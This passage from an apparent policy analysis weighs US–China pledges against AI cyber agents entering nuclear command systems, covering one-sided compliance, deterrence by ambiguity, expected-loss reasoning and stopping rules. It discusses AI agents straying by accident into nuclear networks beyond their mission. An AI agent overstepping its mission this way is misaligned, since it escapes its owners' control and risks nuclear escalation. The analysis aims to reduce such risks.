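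A pledge that only one side kept would put that side at a disadvantage, but how much it lost would depend on what it had given up. China could send agents into American NC3 with or without a pledge. If the United States kept a pledge that China ignored, it would face the same intrusions and also lose the use of its own agents against Chinese NC3. It would still have its human hackers, and its defences would be just as strong unless officials relaxed them because they trusted China's promise. The United States would lose much more under a non-interference pledge, which is one reason to expect governments to prefer a narrower one.

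Some officials may also think that uncertainty helps to prevent war, because a rival that does not know whether its launch orders would get through might be more cautious. A pledge could remove that uncertainty. On the defensive side, a list of protected systems might suggest that all others were acceptable to attack. Joint Base San Antonio reports that Lutton, the deputy commander of US Strategic Command, described the "potential ambiguity with cyber" as very much a focus of the command.

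Gartzke and Lindsay write that "ambiguity does not deter", because a vague cyber threat looks the same as a bluff. They concede that a reputation for skilled hacking may discourage some challenges in general, but say it is less useful in a particular crisis. Doubt about NC3 could also lead a government to give local commanders authority to launch, rather than act more cautiously. Since an unverified pledge would leave much of the doubt in place, it would probably do little to weaken a state's deterrence.

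### What a pledge could do without verification

The condition G < d × L applies to a government that wants to cheat. When an agent enters NC3 by accident, its owner usually gains nothing and may be as alarmed as the victim. G is then close to zero, so even a small chance of exposure gives the owner a reason to prevent the accident, provided that the precautions are not too burdensome. A government can believe that its rival wants to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake without trusting the rival's good intentions.

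Suppose a stopping rule reduces the chance of an accidental entry from 10% a year to 2%. If d is 50% and L is 50, the rule reduces the owner's expected loss by 0.08 × 0.5 × 50, or 2 units a year. The rule is worth having if the losses from delays and abandoned missions are smaller than that. The pledge helps by raising L, because an accident would also break a promise. But a very high L could make the owner afraid to admit an accident.

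A government that took its pledge seriously would also have to turn it into instructions. Lawyers would ask how an agent recognises a nuclear system, and commanders would have to report any agent that strayed into one. War planners could no longer assume that AI agents would disable the enemy's nuclear command network, so they would have less reason to prepare the intrusion in peacetime. These changes could happen without inspections, but officials who saw the pledge as propaganda could prevent them.

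A pledge's effect on how a victim interprets an accident is harder to predict. As the earlier calculation about false signals showed, a pledge can make the intrusions that still happen more alarming. But an owner that had published its orders, sent daily log fingerprints and admitted earlier mistakes would have a better chance of persuading the victim that a new intrusion was also an accident. Patell and Guest similarly argue that restraint in general does not have to reassure a rival completely, only enough that it does not attack first.
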